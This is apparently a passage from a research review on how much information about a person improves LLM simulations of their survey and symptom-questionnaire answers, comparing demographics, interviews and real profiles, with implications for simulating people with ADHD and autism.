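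Park and colleagues offer a model for parts of this design. They compared simulations based on interviews with ones based on demographic details or a short self-description. Their interview script came from outside researchers who wrote it without the study's questionnaires in mind. Participants also answered everything again two weeks later, which shows how much agreement one can reasonably expect. The team estimated how often the interviews contained the answers or clues to them. About one survey question in ten had an answer in the transcript, and about four in ten had some basis there for inferring one.

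A life-story interview of this kind would be a useful addition to simulations of people with ADHD and autism. If a model predicted ASRS scores almost as well from someone's account of their school years and jobs as from their answers to direct questions about attention, it would be doing more than repeating their self-report. Questions about childhood would also give the model information it needs to answer the RAADS-R.

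The analysis should report the signed error for each person and plot it against their real score. To test for stereotyping, researchers could compare how much real and simulated answers vary when total scores are similar. They should also confirm diagnoses, because people who score high on a questionnaire and people with a diagnosis are not the same group.

Claiming that a model does not inflate symptoms would require a paired equivalence test. If the true average error is zero and scores vary as much as they did here, a test with a bound of 5 points on the ASRS would need just over 40 people for an 80% chance of ruling out an error that large. This assumes that real and simulated totals correlate at 0.8. With a correlation of 0.5, the test would need a little over 100 people. A bound of 3 points would require about 115 even at the higher correlation. Testing high and low scorers separately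 would require a sample of this size for each group, if the differences vary about as much within each.

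## What changes when the model knows more about the person

Several teams have compared how a model answers on behalf of the same people when it has more or less information about them. Their questions covered political attitudes, personality, exercise and depression. Research on ADHD and autism still lacks this kind of comparison.

### Demographics, self-descriptions and interviews

The largest comparison, by Park and colleagues, included 1,052 American adults. It first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and used GPT-4o. A revision from November 2026 uses Claude Opus 5.5. Each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life story, family, work, health, money and politics, then completed a national social survey and a personality test.

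The model answered 150 of the survey questions as each person, using five different sets of information about them. The demographic version gave only age, gender, race, political ideology and party. The self-description version gave a short paragraph the participant had written. The survey version gave all of the person's questionnaire answers except the one the model had to predict.

| What the model knew | Survey answers correct | Average error on personality scores (1–5) | Spread of survey answers (real people = 1) |
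|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Other questionnaire answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Interview and questionnaires | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Always choosing the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, so the demographics and the self-description added almost nothing. Accuracy was 9 points higher with the interview than with the demographics, about the same gain as with GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from 56.2% to 65.6%. The newer model is more accurate than GPT-4o with or without the interview.

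Claude Opus 5.5, the newer model, also gives less varied answers. With the interview, the spread of its answers was 0.84 times that of real people, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4o. Some of GPT-4o's variety was probably noise, because it repeated its own answer only 79% of the time when Park and colleagues reran it, while Claude did so 96% of the time.

The self-description may have done badly partly because almost two thirds of the questions concern political, social or moral attitudes. The demographic version stated the person's ideology and party, which people may not mention when they describe themselves. The 18 questions about how people see themselves, including their health and happiness, are a fairer test and the closest to a symptom questionnaire. The model got 45% of these right with demographics, 48% with the self-description and 66% with the interview. The participants matched their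 own earlier answers 76% of the time.

The interview did less to even out accuracy between groups. When the model had only demographics, its accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the political groups it predicted best and worst. The interview reduced this gap to 6.9 points, a change that could be due to chance. Adding the questionnaires reduced it to 5.2 points, the same as the difference in how consistent the groups' own answers were. The interview alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points.

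Park and colleagues also tested for stereotyping by checking whether each simulation agreed more with the real person or with a simulation given only that person's demographics. Simulations based on a self-description agreed with the demographic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 60% of the time. For simulations based on an interview, the figures were 72% and 69%. Only simulations based on both the interview and questionnaires agreed more with the person (73%) than with the demographic simulation (69%). The same test would work for ADHD or autism, with a simulation given only the diagnosis as the comparison.

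Training a model on other people's answers didn't make up for a lack of information about the individual. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same survey questions. It reached 75.2% with the person's interview and questionnaires, but only 62.2% with their demographics.

Park and two of his colleagues have since founded a company that develops simulations of this kind, but they designed the study and collected the data first.

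### Relevance and length

The model was almost as accurate without most of the two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the model relied mainly on what people said rather than how they said it.

An interview helps the model more when it covers the subject of the questions. The participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Nobody mentioned in the interview how they would play, and the interview didn't help the model predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 with the interview, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone.

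This may help explain a less encouraging 2026 result that Park and colleagues discuss. Peng and colleagues gave models more than 500 survey answers from each person and tested them on 19 new studies. The models did barely better than when they had only demographics, and their answers were closer to those demographics-only answers than to the real people's. Perhaps many of the survey answers had little to do with the new studies, but the two projects differ in other ways too.

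Even within one questionnaire, an interview can cover some traits far better than others. The transcripts stated or implied the answers to 84% of the personality questions on neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and low mood, but to only 29% of those on openness to new ideas and experiences. The model did more than look up answers, though, because it still did 5 points better with the interview than with demographics on survey questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly hinted at.

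Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, also found that relevance mattered more than length. They simulated 19 staff members of after-school programmes in the southeastern United States, who had answered 15 questions about their reasons for exercising. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions with only background on the research, with the person's demographics, with a transcript of a 15- to 25-minute interview, or with both the demographics and the transcript.

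The interview affected accuracy more than the demographics did, and it made the answers of the Claude and GPT models more varied. The models' answers still varied less than people's, and they didn't group the questions into the same themes as people's answers did. The largest errors came on negatively worded questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models struggle with emotional nuance, which would also be a problem on symptom questionnaires. With 19 people, the study gives only a rough idea of how the models' accuracy differs from person to person.

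Researchers can also write the interview around the trait they want to measure, as Chiappone and colleagues did for ADHD and autism. *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) bases its questions on personality theory because simulated personality data is usually too uniform. The published version, *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2026), reports three experiments. The interviews made the differences between simulated people more like those between real people, and the simulations also predicted behaviour related to personality.

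*InterviewSim* (2026) found that real interviews worked better than biographical profiles. However, one of its measures is too coarse to reveal modest exaggeration. A language model reads the simulated person's answers and rates each of five traits three times in broad categories such as "high" or "neutral", and the most frequent rating is used.

### Which way the errors go

Most of these results concern accuracy or variety, so they can't show whether a simulation overstates anything. Zhang and colleagues did compare average answers, but overstating someone's enjoyment of exercise is a different problem from overstating symptoms.

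Correlations between questionnaires can't show whether a model overstates symptoms. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models the personality-test answers of 816 people and had the models complete nine other psychological questionnaires as each person. The correlations between questionnaires closely resembled those in the human data. However, adding five points to everyone's score would not have changed these correlations.

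Information about a real person can also make the simulation too consistent. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered more consistently than the real people whose personality profiles it had read. Claude's answers in the study by Park and colleagues were also more consistent than the participants', probably because the model answers with much less randomness than people do. On a symptom questionnaire, a model this consistent might report every sign of inattention for someone who has only a few.

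Park and colleagues' main measure of bias gives the size of the model's error but not its direction. The model's average answer to a survey question was off by 0.31 standard deviations when it was given demographics, 0.20 when given the interview, and 0.16 when given the interview and questionnaires. Two of their other results do show direction, and in both the interview led the model to overshoot.

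When the model had the interview, it typically spread a person's five trait scores on the personality test about 10% further apart than they really were. When it had only the person's questionnaire answers, it put them 7% closer together. The interview seems to have led the model to exaggerate what was distinctive about each person. If the same happened with ADHD, the model would overstate a person's strongest symptoms and understate their weakest, so the effect on the total score is hard to predict.

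Three survey questions asked whether other people are trustworthy, fair and helpful. On a scale from −1 to 1, the participants averaged −0.16 and their interview-based simulations −0.24, while all the other simulations were too trusting. The interview-based simulations may have been less trusting than the participants because the interview asks about arrests, debts, illness and emotional struggles, which could make a life look bleaker than it feels to the person. Nobody has tested this, but an interview that asks almost entirely about ADHD and autistic difficulties might have a similar effect.

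### Adding information to depressed personas

*The Average Patient* measured how extra information about the person affected symptom scores. Seven models completed the PHQ-9 with prompts that ranged from a single line to a full client file. The table gives the result for the typical model. Variety is the diversity of simulated answers as a percentage of the diversity of real answers, compared at the same total score. The third column shows how often a program given one simulated and one real set of answers could pick out the simulated set.

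| What the prompt contained | Variety | Simulated answers spotted (guessing = 50%) | Totals in the intended band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line naming a severity | 16% | 81% | 39% |
| The same, with a reminder that people differ | 29% | 84% | 48% |
| The same, with a biography | 23% | 80% | 47% |
| A target total instead of a severity word | 35% | 69% | 68% |
| Five real answer sheets from the target band | 48% | 68% | 83% |
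| Twelve ready-made TalkDep personas | 41% | 86% | – |
| 400 client descriptions from a set called CACTUS | 39% | 88% | – |
| The same, with an analysis of each client's problems | 37% | 91% | – |

Adding a biography increased the variety of symptoms less than adding a single sentence stating that people with the same severity have different symptoms. Biographical details evidently had little influence on which symptoms appeared in the simulations.

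Giving models five real answer sheets helped the most. The sheets came from other people in the same severity band, so they showed how symptoms combine in real people but gave no information about the simulated patient. Some of the added variety may come from models copying them. Even with these examples, the simulated patients were only about half as varied as real people.

The ready-made personas made the answers more varied but easier to tell from real ones. Perhaps the models responded to differences between the characters without turning them into realistic sets of symptoms. Depending on the model, only 43 to 68% of the 400 CACTUS clients' answer sheets were distinct, compared with 97 to 98% among real people with the same totals.

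Larger models didn't reliably produce more variety than smaller ones from the same family. None of the 52 configurations that *The Average Patient* compared produced more than 57% of the variety found in real people.

### Interviews with a real symptom profile

The most effective remedy was to base each simulated patient on one real person's PHQ-9 answers. When an AI rater scored the interviews, two such patients differed by 3.3 to 4.9 points on average, while two patients described only by a severity word differed by 0.4 to 1.0. Using real answers restored half to two thirds of the variety in the original profiles.

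Simulated patients based on real profiles also lacked some symptoms. The profiles lacked about 19% of the first eight symptoms, so a program that always reported every symptom would be right 81% of the time. An AI assessment program judged correctly whether a symptom was present 96 to 98% of the time, so the test can distinguish the two programs. Patients described only by a severity word have nearly every symptom, so a program that always reported every symptom would look just as good on them.

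The effect on severity was equally large. The program placed 42 to 61% of the patients with real profiles in the right severity band, compared with 20 to 26% of those given a severity word. Testing an assessment program only on label personas would therefore make it look about half as accurate as it is.

Five graduate students without clinical training rated 64 of the transcripts, which gives a check on the AI rater and also shows the direction of the errors:

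| Severity according to the students | Patients with a severity word | Patients with a real profile |
|---|---|---|
| Above the patient's band | 60% | 26% |
| In the band | 35% | 56% |
| Below the band | 5% | 18% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two. Simulated patients given a severity word nearly always erred upwards, while those given a real profile erred in both directions, though still more often upwards. This is the clearest evidence so far that real information about a person reduces overstatement. Part of the improvement may come from a clearer target, since a real profile has an exact total while a severity word is ambiguous.

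### Details that a model makes up

Real profiles and interviews are expensive to collect, so many researchers let a language model write the personas. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects the results. They began with census data on age, sex, race and state for 1,000 people in each American state. Six open models then added facts such as income and occupation, then subjective details such as political views and hobbies, and in the most elaborate version wrote a free-form life story.

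The simulated people then voted in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. The more the model had written about them, the further the results moved to the left of the real ones. When Llama 3.1 70B generated both the life stories and the votes, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. The shift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models' training data probably included those results.

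Li and colleagues had each model answer for personas that the other models had written, and the pattern remained. The plain census personas, which contained the least information, came closest to the real vote. On other subjects, the simulated answers shifted as the personas became more elaborate. For example, more of them favored an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper ordinary one. There were no real answers to compare these with, so this shift can't be shown to be an error.

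A model that writes a life story has to add details, and if most of them are typical, each one pushes the persona further in the same direction. A model expanding "a student with ADHD" into a page of text might keep adding details like lost homework and interrupted lessons. Li and colleagues didn't study diagnoses, so this possibility is only a reason to check a generated persona before using it. Earlier results on national attitudes also show that invented attributes can flatten differences instead of exaggerating them.

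But invented information isn't always harmful. *The Average Patient* also gave models artificial PHQ-9 profiles from a statistical model based on national survey data. In interviews, the simulated patients with these profiles were about as varied as those with real ones. Symptoms were about as common in the artificial profiles as in the survey because the statistical model had learned from real answers, a constraint that a language model writing a life story doesn't have. However, the profiles didn't reproduce how physical symptoms such as poor sleep and tiredness tend to occur together in real people.

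### What this means for ADHD and autism

None of these experiments covered ADHD or autism, and every simulation in the study of 26 Italian adults used an interview. So it is unknown whether giving a model more information about a person makes it overstate the symptoms of either condition less.

The depression results suggest a better way to write ADHD personas for teacher training. The high-intensity students in the Berlin studies had almost every symptom. A persona based on one real adult's ASRS answers would have some symptoms very often and others never, and a trainee would have to find out which. An autism persona could use someone's AQ answers in the same way, and might have trouble with small talk but not with changes of plan.

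Personas of this kind would suit practice conversations and software testing. They couldn't replace respondents on the ASRS or the AQ, because the prompt would already contain the answers. To simulate those responses, researchers need information that is relevant to the symptoms but doesn't repeat the questionnaire, such as an interview or answers to other questionnaires. In the study by Park and colleagues, answers to other questionnaires predicted the level of people's personality traits better than the interview did.

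Models may also exaggerate mild symptoms even when they have real information about the person. When patients in the depression interviews had a symptom on "several days", the lowest rating above "not at all", the students rated it as more frequent in 75% of cases, and the AI rater did so in 91%. The ADHD personas whose prompts said "sometimes" also tended to score closer to "often". A simulated student whose profile includes occasional restlessness might therefore seem restless most of the time.
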